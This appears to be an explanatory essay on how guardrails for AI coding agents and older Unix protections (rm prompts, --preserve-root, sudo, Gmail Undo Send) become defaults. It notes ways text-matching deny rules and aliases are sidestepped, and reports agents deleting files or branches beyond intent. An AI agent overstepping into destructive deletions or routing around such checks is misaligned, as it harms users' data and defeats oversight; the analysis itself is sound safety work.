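# How safety features move from individual users' workarounds into AI platform defaults

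## What are agent guardrails, and when is one a default?

An AI agent is an AI model that writes replies and also uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or opening web pages. A guardrail is anything outside the model that prevents, limits or reverses a harmful action. Some guardrails ship with the agent. Users build others, and sometimes the vendor (the company or project that makes the agent) then builds something similar into the product. A guardrail is a default when users get it without changing any setting. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex especially need guardrails because they work on a programmer's own files through the command line, where deletions usually can't be undone.

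### The path of one command

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project. The model looks through the folders and picks out two, `build` and `old-data`, as clutter. It can't delete them itself, so it produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool (here Bash, the command-line shell) and gives the command to run, `rm -rf build old-data`. On Unix-like systems, that command deletes both folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation or moving them to a trash folder. The project can regenerate `build` at any time, but `old-data` holds the only copy of some survey results.

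One guardrail acts before the model makes the call. Claude Code loads a text file, CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session, and the developer may have written "never delete data files" in it. Anthropic describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration". The model receives the text as a message and tries to follow it, but compliance isn't guaranteed. Long files make compliance worse (Anthropic suggests staying under 200 lines), and when two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Here, the model may have received the instruction and still treated `old-data` as leftovers.

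Claude Code is the program that runs outside the model and passes its commands to the shell, which the model cannot reach any other way. It puts each call through a fixed series of checks, which Anthropic documents for developers who build their own agents on the same software. Hooks, which are the user's own scripts, run first. Anthropic's guide to them includes one that refuses any command containing `rm -rf` and gives the model the reason. Deny rules come next and block any call they match. Ask rules then make Claude Code ask the user before continuing. Anthropic explains that a deny rule overrides any allow rule, however specific, so someone who denies every `aws` command cannot make an exception for `aws s3 ls`.

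If nothing has stopped the command yet, the permission mode setting determines whether it needs approval and who or what gives it. One mode Anthropic documents, acceptEdits, is for people who would rather review changes afterwards. It approves `rm` inside the project folder along with ordinary edits, so the command would delete both folders without asking for approval. The bypassPermissions mode approves nearly everything. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, decides in the user's place. By default, it blocks actions such as irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions on every plan have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

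Suppose this developer has chosen Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most commands. It still checks for an allow rule first. A rule that covers every `rm` command would let ours run without a prompt, perhaps months after the developer wrote the rule and forgot about it. The permission prompt appears only when no rule applies. It shows the command and a choice of answers, and it is the only point in Manual mode at which a person is sure to see the command before it runs. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" can save a new allow rule for later sessions in the same repository. A developer who chooses "No" can add a comment, which the model receives as the reason for the refusal.

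If the developer presses Yes, a wrapper could still help. Some people put a small script named `rm` ahead of the real program in the shell's search path, so that folders go to a trash folder instead of being deleted. This protects against mistakes by people as well as by agents, but a command that uses the full path `/bin/rm` bypasses it.

If the sandbox is on, the operating system next limits what the command can reach. In Anthropic's version, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any directories the user has added. That would protect the developer's other projects and family photos, but not the survey results, which are inside the project folder, where the agent needs to write to do its job.

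Restore points don't help here either. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt, and the user can rewind to it. But it tracks only the changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so it can't undo a deletion by shell command. The developer loses the survey results unless they have a backup or have committed the folder to version control.

### An instruction and a check fail differently

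The sentence in CLAUDE.md and a deny rule for `rm` may have the same purpose. The instruction fails when the model misreads it, weighs it against something else or no longer has it in its context. An instruction that the user gives only in conversation can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. Claude Code applies the deny rule whatever the model decides, but the rule fails when a command takes a form that its author did not foresee.

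That happens easily because these rules compare text. A rule against `rm` catches `rm -rf old-data`, even when the model chains it after a harmless command. But it misses the same program called by its full path, or a short Python script that deletes the folder itself. Anthropic says a rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program."

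A sandbox doesn't have the spelling problem, because the operating system checks each attempt to write, whatever program makes it, but it has other gaps. A University of Vermont guide points out that Claude Code can reach a user's files through its built-in file tools or through the shell, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Claude Code's own sandbox covers only the shell. A UT Austin lecture reduces the subject to two decisions users should make deliberately: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Codex has a separate setting for each.

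The auto mode classifier is an awkward case because it runs outside the agent, which cannot overrule it, but is also a model that works by judgement. It also gives plain instructions some force. If the user types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that its standing rules would allow, for as long as that message remains in the transcript. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

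### Five stages, from private fix to enforced rule

How many people a guardrail protects depends on who has it and who can switch it off. A guardrail can be at any of five stages.

| Stage | Whom it protects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private fix | The person who made it | A developer's own hook that refuses `rm -rf` |
| Shared tool | Anyone who installs it | The same hook, published for others to copy |
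| Vendor option | Users who switch it on | The sandbox in Claude Code |
| Default | Everyone who has not switched it off | The sandbox in Codex |
| Enforced rule | Everyone under the rule, who cannot switch it off | A company's requirement that its staff keep Codex in the sandbox |

The sandbox appears three times because the same guardrail can be at different stages in different places. In Claude Code it is off until the user runs the command `/sandbox` or changes a settings file. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off and an operating-system sandbox that typically confines it to the current workspace. A Codex user can lift all of these restrictions with one flag, `--yolo` for short, so the sandbox is only a default.

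OpenAI goes further for its own use of Codex. Its managed requirements permit only the "read-only" and "workspace-write" sandbox modes, so programmers cannot choose an unrestricted one. Whether a guardrail can be switched off therefore depends on the person, since an administrator can still rewrite the requirements file. Anthropic lets organisations impose its shell sandbox in a similar way. It also publishes an example container with a firewall that teams can copy into their projects, but it calls this a convention because Claude Code runs just as well outside the container.

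Few guardrails pass through every stage, and many private fixes are only ever used on the machine they were written for. Auto mode moved from option to default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview that developers had to enable with a flag, and on August 14, 2026 it became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Support for AGENTS.md, a file where many projects keep standing instructions for coding agents, seems to have skipped the option stage. Claude Code did not read the file at first, so users added an import line, a link between two files or a hook that printed the contents. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code has read it by default when the project has no CLAUDE.md.

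The opposite change also happens. When Claude Code recognises an `rm` aimed at the root of the disk, the home directory or the whole project folder, no allow rule can approve it. Claude Code stops for such a command even in bypassPermissions mode. In version 2.1.311, Anthropic added an environment variable, CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS, that lets these deletions run without a prompt in that mode only. For people who use that mode, something close to an enforced rule became a default.

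Defaults can also vary with how and where an agent is used. Claude Code starts in auto mode in a terminal but in Manual mode when another program launches it for a single unattended run. OpenAI's Codex recommends different settings depending on whether a folder is under version control. A setting that is on may also have no effect. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, commands run without it unless the user has set the program to exit instead.

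### Workarounds that add protection, and workarounds that remove it

A workaround is a fix that users make because the product doesn't do what they need. Some workarounds add protection, such as the hook against `rm -rf`, a container around the agent, or a line of capital letters in CLAUDE.md. Others remove protection, usually because it interrupts too often.

Workarounds that remove a guardrail are very common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic put rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules for a whole interpreter, such as Python, at another 43%. A rule for Python is nearly as broad as a rule for everything, since a Python script can delete a folder just as `rm` can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.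 It is unlikely that all these users wanted less safety. Most presumably wanted fewer questions, and the product offered no safer way to get that.

Vendors respond both to the protections users add and to the guardrails they remove. When users add a protection, the vendor can infer that the product guards too little and build what is missing. If they remove a guardrail because it is too burdensome, the vendor can make it less so, replace it or try to limit the damage. Anthropic has done some of each. Auto mode replaces most prompts and suspends very broad allow rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also refuses to start in bypassPermissions mode with root (full administrator) privileges, except inside a recognised sandbox.

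The two kinds often occur together. A developer who runs the agent in a container and then turns off every prompt has added one guardrail and removed another. Anthropic recommends this combination to people who want to skip the prompts.

### What counts as evidence that users came first

Three kinds of record can support the claim that a feature came from its users. The first is a public post, older than the feature, in which someone outside the company asks for it. The second is a statement by the company about where the idea came from. The third is an earlier public tool that did the same job.

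None of these kinds of evidence is conclusive alone. A request proves that someone outside the vendor wanted the feature, but the vendor may already have been building it, so a vendor's reply on the same page makes the evidence much stronger. An earlier tool proves that the idea existed and perhaps that it worked, but not that anyone at the vendor had looked at it. Makers know their own reasons best, but they write their accounts afterwards, and a company has some interest in appearing to listen.

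A maker's statement can also name more than one source for a feature. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* begins with users who grow tired of approving prompts, some of whom turn to a flag that skips them all. It also cites an internal log of incidents at Anthropic. One example adapted from that log resembles our tidy-up example: a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete. Auto mode therefore came from both users' habits and staff experience, though Anthropic does not say how much each contributed. The evidence is weaker in the AGENTS.md case. Anthropic now tells users how to remove their old workarounds, so it knew about them, but it does not say that they prompted the change.

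Resemblance is even weaker evidence of who learned from whom. In Codex's Auto-review feature, as OpenAI describes it, a separate agent grades requests to act outside the sandbox, which looks a lot like auto mode. But both products ask for approvals, and handing some of them to a second model is a fairly obvious idea that two teams could have had independently. The two sandboxes also look alike, and the documented reason is that both vendors use Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, and the open-source program bubblewrap on Linux. A user's homemade sandbox from a year earlier would very likely have used the same tools, so its likeness to the vendors' sandboxes wouldn't show whether they had learned from it.

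## Did asking before each deletion protect Unix users?

People were losing files to `rm` decades before AI agents could run it. The command removes an entry from a directory, which on Unix is a list that pairs names with files. One file can have several names, or links, and when `rm` removes the last one, "the file is destroyed", according to the *rm(1)* page of the UNIX Programmer's Manual (Seventh Edition, 1979). The data may stay on the disk until the system reuses the space, but Unix has no standard command to recover it. `rm` needs permission to change the directory that lists the file, but not the file itself.

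The Seventh Edition gave `rm` three options. As in the earlier `rm -rf` example, `-r` deletes whole folders and `-f` suppresses prompts. The third, `-i` for "interactive", makes `rm` prompt the user before deleting each file. Running `rm -i a b c` therefore produces three prompts, and `rm` deletes each file only if the user answers y.

### Unix's own authors supplied the question

Old manuals suggest that asking before each deletion began with Unix's creators, rather than with users demanding `rm -i` after a run of accidents. In the UNIX 6th Edition's *rm(I)* (1973), `rm` has only the options `-f` and `-r`, and it asks only about files that lack write permission. *DSW (I)* (1971), in the first Unix manual, describes a separate program, `dsw`, that types the name of each file in a directory and deletes the file if the user types y. The page lists the program's owners as "dmr, ken", meaning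 Dennis Ritchie and Ken Thompson, who created Unix at Bell Labs.

`dsw` was written a year earlier to delete one particular file whose name contained a character that was hard to type, not as a precaution. Its author wrote it in two minutes. Dennis Ritchie (1981) posted the original documentation to a Unix discussion group in *1970 dsw manual page (honest)*. A user set a number on the switches at the front of the computer, and `dsw` printed the name of the file at that position in the directory. It then left behind a second program that would delete the file if the user ran it. The "bugs" entry in the documentation includes a proposal that `dsw` should go through a directory and ask y or n about each file, followed by the comment "Better, it should be an option of rm(1)".

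The first improvement had arrived by 1971. The second took until the Seventh Edition, and the UNIX 6th Edition's *dsw(I)* (1972) still documents a separate program. The makers supplied the option, but they were also the system's heaviest users and were solving their own problem of how to pick files out of a directory. Asking before every deletion was a different idea, and anyone with a settings file could set it up.

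### One line in root's settings

An alias is an abbreviation that the shell expands before it runs a command. If a user's startup file contains `alias rm='rm -i'`, every `rm` typed at the keyboard becomes `rm -i`, which asks before each deletion. Users shared this line with each other. On a Debian mailing list in April 1999, John Stevenson recommended it to anyone who wanted "a little bit of safety".

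Red Hat, a company that packaged and sold Linux, put the same line into `/root/.bashrc`, which holds the settings for root, the administrator's account that can delete anything on the machine. It also added matching lines for the commands that copy and move files. Everyone who logged in as root on a new Red Hat system got the prompts without asking for them, which made the alias a default. It isn't clear that Red Hat took the idea from users. The aliases had already been in several Red Hat releases by June 1999, so Stevenson's message is too late to show that it did.

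*Harmful aliases* (torben, 1999), a complaint filed in Red Hat's public bug tracker in June, reported that people who didn't want to confirm every deletion got used to typing `rm -f`. That option overrides Red Hat's alias, which makes `rm` ask about every file, but it also turns off the question `rm` normally asks before deleting a read-only file. If a folder holds three files and the owner has made one read-only to protect it, ordinary `rm` deletes two and asks about the third. With the alias, `rm` asks about all three, and `rm -f` deletes all three without asking. Someone who types `rm -f` out of habit because of the alias is therefore worse protected than if Red Hat had left the command alone. torben removed the aliases from every Red Hat machine within reach and had heard no complaints.

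In a second report, *aliases in .bashrc are very annoying*, Trond Eivind Glomsrød (2000) described people who left the prompts on but pressed y all the time without looking, and called this the "massive y syndrom". About an hour later, Ignacio Vazquez-Abrams defended the prompts. He found them annoying too, but thought they were useful for beginners, whom Red Hat did not want to scare away, and pointed out that anyone else could edit the lines out. Daniel Roesen replied that people who type before thinking must learn, "perhaps the hard way". In January 2001 Nick Urbanik added a quotation from the *Unix System Administration Handbook*, which calls such aliases "in poor taste" and advises against "protecting" users from Unix. Three days later, Bill Nottingham wrote that Red Hat had discussed the matter internally and would leave the aliases as they were, but gave no reasons. The report's final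 status is WONTFIX.

Vazquez-Abrams had a fair point about who bears the burden. An expert can delete one line in a minute, but a beginner doesn't know there is a line to add. Beginners are also the most likely to misjudge what `rm *` will match. But Red Hat's setting applied equally to an administrator clearing out hundreds of log files, who was being trained dozens of times a day to press y.

Another objection concerns machines where `rm` doesn't ask first. In *Re: the ~ files*, David Maze answered Stevenson's advice by suggesting that people leave `rm` alone and create a new command, such as `delete`, that stands for `rm -i`. Maze argued that people used to an `rm` that asks will sooner or later type `rm *` on a system without the alias, expecting a question about each file, and get none. Someone used to typing `delete` would get an error message there and lose nothing.

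Six years later, someone switched to the root account and ran `\rm -rf *`, apparently in the directory that contains the whole system. In *SUMMARY*, Grzegorz Bakalarski (2005) collected advice on the accident from fellow administrators of Solaris, Sun Microsystems' version of Unix, and counted their suggestions as votes. The `rm -i` alias came first with seven, and limiting root access with `sudo` or a similar tool got six. Colin Bigam, whose reply Bakalarski thought the most thorough, warned, as Maze had, against conveniences that cause harm when people work on machines without them.

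The winning suggestion would not have saved the files, because the backslash in `\rm` makes the shell ignore any alias. Even without the backslash, `-f` would have cancelled the `-i`. People type that backslash deliberately, so the person had very likely met the alias before and learned to bypass it, much as torben had described.

GNU, the free-software project whose `rm` most Linux systems use, offers a compromise between asking about every file and not asking at all. GNU's *rm (1)* documents an option, `-I`, that prompts once for the whole operation, and only when the command names more than three files or deletes folders recursively. A user deleting two hundred files then confirms once instead of two hundred times. However, `-I` adds no prompt when a user deletes one wrong file by name.

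### What repetition does to attention

Neither Glomsrød nor the people who disagreed offered measurements. It remains unknown how many files the alias saved or how often root users pressed y without reading. But researchers have since tested the underlying claim on other kinds of dialog. They call the effect habituation, in which a response weakens as its trigger is repeated.

For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell ran a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Each user saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog, which differed in features such as how polite the wording was and whether the buttons made the choice look voluntary. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Politeness and voluntary-sounding buttons lowered the acceptance rate, contrary to what social psychology would predict. Böhme and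 Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence screens had trained people to click. If they are right, part of the habit of typing "y" comes from other programs, and users may bring it to a prompt they've never seen.

The largest body of data gives a more mixed picture. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users continued past 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome, and past 9.1% and 18.0% of phishing warnings. They continued past 33.0% of security certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. A browser shows these when it can't confirm that a site is what it claims to be. Users therefore heeded most warnings in five of the six cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody reads them.

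Within Chrome's certificate warnings, though, the pattern looks like Glomsrød's syndrome. The most common error made up 56% of the warnings, and users continued past it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users continued past those warnings 57.4% of the time. About half of the clicks past the most common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt did not assign warnings at random, so frequency may not fully explain the difference. Some of the common errors probably came from harmless sites that people visited often, where clicking through was sensible.

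Technical skill was no obvious protection either, which matters here because most people who work as root are technical. Linux users continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The order was reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so the pattern isn't general.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people as they looked at security warnings, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell considerably less when the warning changed its appearance each time.

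To test whether less activity in the visual areas means worse decisions, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. Each day the students chose three apps to download and rate, and each download brought up a list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that requested one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had used a quiz to check that they knew which four. The students saw 7,248 lists, about a third of which contained a forbidden permission. At the start they refused 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, students who always saw the same design refused 55%, and those who saw a changing design refused 76%.

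This experiment is the closest of these to `rm -i`. The students knew the right answer and had agreed to give it, yet most of the lists they saw were harmless, and they gradually stopped checking. In a separate five-day experiment with brain imaging and eye tracking, Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovers overnight. That slightly supports Vazquez-Abrams's case, since a beginner's attention has time to recover between questions if they delete only a few files a week.

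One could object that the students had little to lose, whereas a root user who answers wrongly may destroy a server. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated an earlier experiment in which people dismiss a series of pop-up windows until one tells them to answer differently. They then ran an extended version with 1,236 participants recruited online, who earned a little money for each harmless window they clicked through and lost all of it if they clicked through one they should have heeded. Participants again became habituated, but the threat of loss significantly reduced careless answers, and larger sums worked better than small ones. Losing the money once made people more attentive, at least for a short while. As Busse and colleagues acknowledge, reading the windows was the participants' whole job. That is rarely true of someone deleting files as part of another task.

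Habituation can also spread from one message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings they had never seen. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect. But `rm -i` asks all its questions in the same format. In GNU's 2006 version, a user who typed `rm -ir /`, which would delete the entire system, was asked whether to "descend into write-protected directory", in a prompt that looked much like the one for any other folder.

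These results support Glomsrød more than they support Red Hat's decision, but people don't ignore all warnings equally. Browser users heeded malware warnings, which are almost never false alarms, far more than Chrome's certificate warnings, which often are. A confirmation question seems more useful the more often "no" is the right answer, and someone who types `rm` nearly always does want to delete the file. Programmers now describe the same habit with AI agents. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) clicked through repeated permission prompts without looking closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming files, and in 80 of them users had set the agent to run without asking.

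### Refusing a command that almost nobody needs

The manual that introduced `-i` in 1979 also describes a protection that worked without prompting the user. `rm` refused to delete `..`, the Unix name for the folder one level up, to avoid "antisocial consequences". A user trying to remove hidden files, whose names begin with a dot, might type `rm -r .*`, and `.*` also matches `..`.

Sun applied the same idea to the root directory, written `/`, which contains every other file and folder. In March 2003 John Beck of Sun asked the group that maintains POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, to allow `rm` to refuse to delete it. Beck was worried about scripts with lines such as `rm -rf $VARIABLE1/$VARIABLE2`. If neither variable is set, the shell runs `rm -rf /`. According to an account from inside Sun, this had happened to customers who misapplied a Solaris patch. Asking for confirmation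 would not have helped them, because the `-f` option turns off such prompts. Beck argued that no one would plausibly want the result of `rm -rf /`. The group accepted the change that May for a later edition of the standard, and Solaris 10 shipped with the refusal.

GNU's developers added an option called `--preserve-root` in November 2003 but left it off by default. Hardly anyone could benefit from it, because people who accidentally delete the root directory aren't thinking about that directory and so wouldn't remember to type the option.

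The idea met resistance when Perry Metzger asked in October 2004 whether NetBSD, another free Unix-like system, should copy Solaris. Soda Noriyuki (2004), in *Re: forbidding rm -rf /*, asked what would happen if someone typed `rm -rf *` in the root directory. The shell replaces `*` with the names of everything there before `rm` starts, so `rm` receives a list of folders, not `/` itself. Rui Paulo (2004), in *Re: forbidding rm -rf /*, agreed that there were too many ways to wreck a system for this one to be worth blocking, and added that the change took away control that root ought to have.

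A new draft of the POSIX standard led GNU to protect the root directory by default. On August 31, 2006, Paul Eggert (2006) told the developers in *coreutils 'rm /' incompatibility with 2006-06-30 draft POSIX* that the draft required `rm` to print an error and do nothing more when asked to delete the root directory. Solaris 10 already complied and GNU did not. Eggert preferred the Solaris behaviour anyway, since it "avoids common user errors", and asked for `--preserve-root` to become the default for `rm`. The developers made the change three days later, almost three years after introducing the option. The request that finally succeeded cited both the POSIX requirement and the risk of user error.

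GNU's manual explains the protection with the command `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, in which the user meant `/tmp/junk` but typed an extra space. The shell splits a command at its spaces, so `rm` is told to delete both `/`, which contains the whole system, and `tmp/junk` in the current directory. An older `rm`, run as root, would start deleting the whole system. Since the change, GNU's `rm` refuses to delete `/` and prints an error, so the user can spot the stray space. The alias would not have helped, again because of `-f`.

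The protection is as narrow as Soda said. If the extra space comes one folder later, as in `rm -rf /home /junk`, GNU's `rm` will delete every user's home directory. Paulo's worry about control was easier to address, because an administrator who wants to erase everything can add `--no-preserve-root`.

| Command, run as root | Older `rm` | Older `rm` with the alias | GNU `rm` since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
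| `rm *` in a folder of 200 ordinary files | Deletes them all | Asks 200 questions | Deletes them all |
| `rm -rf / tmp/junk` | Starts deleting the system | Starts deleting the system | Refuses `/` |
| `rm -rf *` in the root directory | Starts deleting the system | Starts deleting the system | Starts deleting the system |

Three related commands never got the same default. `chmod` changes who may use a file, and `chown` and `chgrp` change which user or group owns it. Running them on the whole system by mistake can leave it unusable. GNU's manual calls them "arguably more dangerous" than `rm` in this situation, because they often work much faster and so do more damage before an alert user can stop them. They accept `--preserve-root`, but it is off by default because tradition and POSIX require them to work on `/` when told to. Eggert's request had made the same exception. The manual suggests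 that people who want the protection put the option in an alias.

The refusal in `rm` has one large advantage over the alias. People almost never see it, so they have no reason to learn a way around it and no chance to get used to it. But it works only because the command it blocks is practically always a mistake. Most accidental deletions come from commands that would be right in other circumstances. In the earlier example of an agent tidying a project, `rm -rf old-data` would have been correct if the folder had held leftovers, and only the developer knew that it held the survey results.

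## How did sudo and Gmail's Undo Send reach everyone?

Some protections work without anyone deciding whether a particular action is a mistake. The Unix command `sudo` lets administrators use full power over a machine for one command at a time and otherwise work as ordinary users. Gmail's Undo Send holds each outgoing message for a few seconds so the sender can stop it. Both started with people who wanted protection from their own mistakes, and both are now defaults. `sudo` took at least twenty years to become a default, and Undo Send took nine or ten.

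### Administrators forgot that they were root

The traditional way to use the root account is `su`, a command that asks for root's password and then opens a session as root. Every command typed in that session runs with root's powers until the person exits. Suppose an administrator uses `su` to restart a printer, answers the phone, and comes back to delete some old files, forgetting that the root session is still open. If they are in the wrong folder, they could delete system files that an ordinary account wouldn't have permission to delete.

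Robert Coggeshall, who ran the Unix machines at the State University of New York at Buffalo, described this problem in an interview with Hackaday, a website for electronics and computing hobbyists. He and a colleague, Cliff Spencer, wrote a short program that combined two existing Unix functions, one that changes the account a program runs under and one that starts the command the user typed. When the command ends, the user is still in an ordinary session, so they don't have to remember to leave an administrator session.

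Sudo's history file dates the program to "around 1980" and says it ran on 4.1BSD. Berkeley released that version of Unix in 1981, so the date is probably a little early.

### Five programs in nine days

At first `sudo` spread only to a few other research groups. Other administrators had been working on the same problem, and in December 1985 some of them shared their solutions on net.sources, a Usenet group where programmers posted code. *asroot* (Szabo, 1985) offered a small program for running one command as root. Over the next eight days, four more people replied with their own programs.

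| Program and who posted it | Date | Who could use it | Password | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `asroot`, Kevin Szabo | December 6 | Anyone with an account on the machine | None | None |
| `enable`, Karl Kleinpaste | December 8 | Its owner, or one chosen group | None | None |
| `sudo`, Clifford Spencer | December 9 | People on a list | None | Commands run |
| `force`, Paul Summers | December 10 | One chosen group | Root's | None |
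| `sudo`, Don Gworek | December 14 | People on a list, with limits for each | None | Commands run, and refusals |

Szabo and Kleinpaste had different dangers in mind. Szabo was the only user of his machine and didn't want to work as root all the time, since "you can clobber yourself", but he found `su` slow for a single command. His workaround, `asroot`, reduced the risk of such accidents but skipped the password to save time, and he warned in capital letters that it was a massive security hole on any shared machine. Kleinpaste did use `enable` on shared machines, but kept it in a private directory that nobody else could open. Typed without a command, `enable` opened a full root session, so a user could still forget they were root.

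Summers worried about a stranger sitting down at an unattended terminal and complained about the "rash" of programs that made people root without a password. `force` asked for root's password and compared it with an encrypted copy stored inside the program, so someone had to recompile it whenever root's password changed.

Spencer's `sudo` checked for the user's name in a file and would not run if anyone except root could edit that file. It also logged each command. The code includes a comment about the logging, "some find this offensive", so Buffalo's administrators had evidently argued about it, or Spencer expected others to.

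Gworek's version, from Buffalo, could limit a person to certain commands. According to its manual, this limit was weak because some programs, such as text editors, let the user start a shell. Anyone allowed to run one of those programs as root could then do anything. The posted code also had a hole not described in the manual. It checked only as many letters of a command's name as the user had typed, so a person allowed to run only `shutdown` could type `sudo sh` and get a root shell.

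On December 14 a reader, Tom Christiansen, pointed out that `su` could already run a single command, with `su -f root -c` and the command in quotation marks, and asked "why reinvent the wheel?" He added that `su` doesn't need recompiling when root's password changes, which makes sense only as a reply to `force`, though Hackaday presents his remark as an early case of internet trolling aimed at `sudo`. His objection was good against `force` but poor against `sudo`, because `su` requires every user to know root's password and `sudo` does not.

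Secondary accounts differ on when `sudo` became public. Hackaday gives December 15, 1985. The sudo history file credits the December posting to the five people named in Gworek's manual, including Spencer and Gworek. Both accounts probably refer to Gworek's message, which is archived with a time of 11:59 p.m. on December 14. Neither mentions Spencer's own post of December 9. An older sudo history file, which Apple published with its copy of the program, omits the 1985 thread and credits Garth Snyder of the University of Colorado with releasing `sudo` in the summer of 1986.

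At least two of the programs were older than the discussion. Summers dated `force` to October 1985, and Spencer's file is dated November. Szabo's post prompted people to share fixes they had kept private. Everything Sysadmin's *Remembering Evi Nemeth* describes another fix, `slide`, which was popular at Rutgers University and let permitted users become root without a password. A reader recalls a similar command, `su2`, in a comment there. Several groups of administrators had the same need, and any of them could write a program to meet it in an afternoon, because Unix lets root install a program that gives root's powers to whoever runs it.

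### A textbook and two operating systems

`sudo` took much longer to spread than to write. Coggeshall and others helped maintain Snyder's enhanced version at the University of Colorado in Boulder for five years. In 1991 a consulting firm paid for a rewrite, which became the "official" version but had no further releases. Todd Miller, also at Colorado, published a competing version in 1994 that fixed bugs and supported more kinds of Unix. Most `sudo` users since then have used Miller's version, which he still maintains.

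Everything Sysadmin gives much of the credit for `sudo`'s success to Evi Nemeth, who taught at Colorado. She encouraged Miller to work on it, demonstrated it every year at a conference for system administrators, and included it in the *Unix System Administration Handbook*, which also called the `rm` aliases "in poor taste".

By then the need had grown. When a department had one large computer, three or four administrators could share root's password. Once every employee had a Unix workstation, often with the same root password on all of them, an administrator couldn't give someone the password for their own machine without giving away the rest. The Everything Sysadmin blogger worked at a site with 120 workstations and spent a week writing a special command to let people eject their own CD-ROMs. With `sudo`, that would have taken a change to a settings file. Later versions of `sudo` also ask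 for the user's own password, which deals with Summers's stranger at the terminal without anyone having to share root's password.

All of these people chose to install `sudo`. It became a default when operating system makers stopped giving users a working root account. Mark Shuttleworth's *Announcing Ubuntu 4.10* (October 20, 2004) introduced the first release of Ubuntu, a free version of Linux for ordinary computers. It mentions Firefox and an office suite but not `sudo`. Ubuntu's manual page *sudo_root(8)* (February 8, 2006) explains how to go back to a traditional root account but adds "This is not recommended!" Ubuntu still locks root's password by default. In 2009, Linux Pro Magazine's *Happybuntu! 5 Years Ubuntu* credited Ubuntu with making `sudo` the de facto default.

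It is less certain when Apple disabled the root account in Mac OS X. On a Fedora mailing list in 2012, Chris Murphy recalled that this happened in about 1999, but Kevin Wright, a former Apple build engineer, replied that root had worked for them since 2001. Both could be right, since a user can switch the account back on. The current arrangement was in place by March 2006, when lessthan0 wrote in *Sudo vs. Root*, on the technology site Slashdot, that root is off and the first person to set up the computer can use `sudo`.

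The two companies gave partly different reasons. A manual for Apple's server system tells administrators to use `sudo` because, if several people log in as root, the logs can't show who did what. Ubuntu also mentions logs, but the first benefits *sudo_root (8)* lists are that users have one password fewer to forget and that the installer can ask fewer questions. It also says that typing a password before a major change "should make you think about the consequences". The experiments on habituation make this effect doubtful for people who type the password twenty times a day. The main protection doesn't depend on the password prompt, because a command typed without `sudo` has only ordinary powers, whether or not the user is paying attention.

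`sudo` doesn't check what a command does, though, so `sudo rm -rf /home` deletes everyone's files. Not everyone accepts the default, either. An article on Red Hat's website argues that professional administrators should work in a root session, and shows how to open one with `sudo su -` and then set a root password. Gworek's manual had already suggested using `sudo csh` instead of logging in as root. Both commands open the kind of session that Coggeshall and Spencer were trying to avoid.

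Sudo's original release had 153 lines of code, according to Hackaday, and Debian's current package has about 114,000 lines of C. More code leaves more room for bugs, and because sudo runs as root, a single bug can give an intruder control of the whole machine. OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like system, replaced `sudo` with a much smaller program in October 2015. Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, switched to sudo-rs, a rewrite in a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Sudo is a default on Ubuntu and macOS, but Microsoft's Sudo for Windows, introduced in 2024, is a separate program that uses Windows' own approval prompt and stays off until the user turns it on.

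### Undo Send recalls nothing

When a Gmail user presses Send, an "Undo" notice appears. If the user clicks it in time, the message reopens as a draft. *New in Labs* (Leggett, 2009), which introduced the feature, explained that it "can't pull back an email that's already gone", so Gmail waited five seconds before sending each message.

Undo Send probably holds messages on Google's servers, not in the user's browser. An article in Vice, based on correspondence with Leggett, puts the delay there, and Leggett promised that a message would still go out if the browser crashed. BetaNews' *Much ado about undo* (2009) concluded from a trial that the browser held the message. The Vice writer thought "Delay Send" might be a more honest name, but Leggett replied that it would confuse people, who might sit around waiting for the message to go.

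AOL had earlier let its members take back a message after sending it, but only from other AOL members who hadn't opened it. A delay works for any recipient because the message hasn't left yet, but the sender must notice the mistake almost at once.

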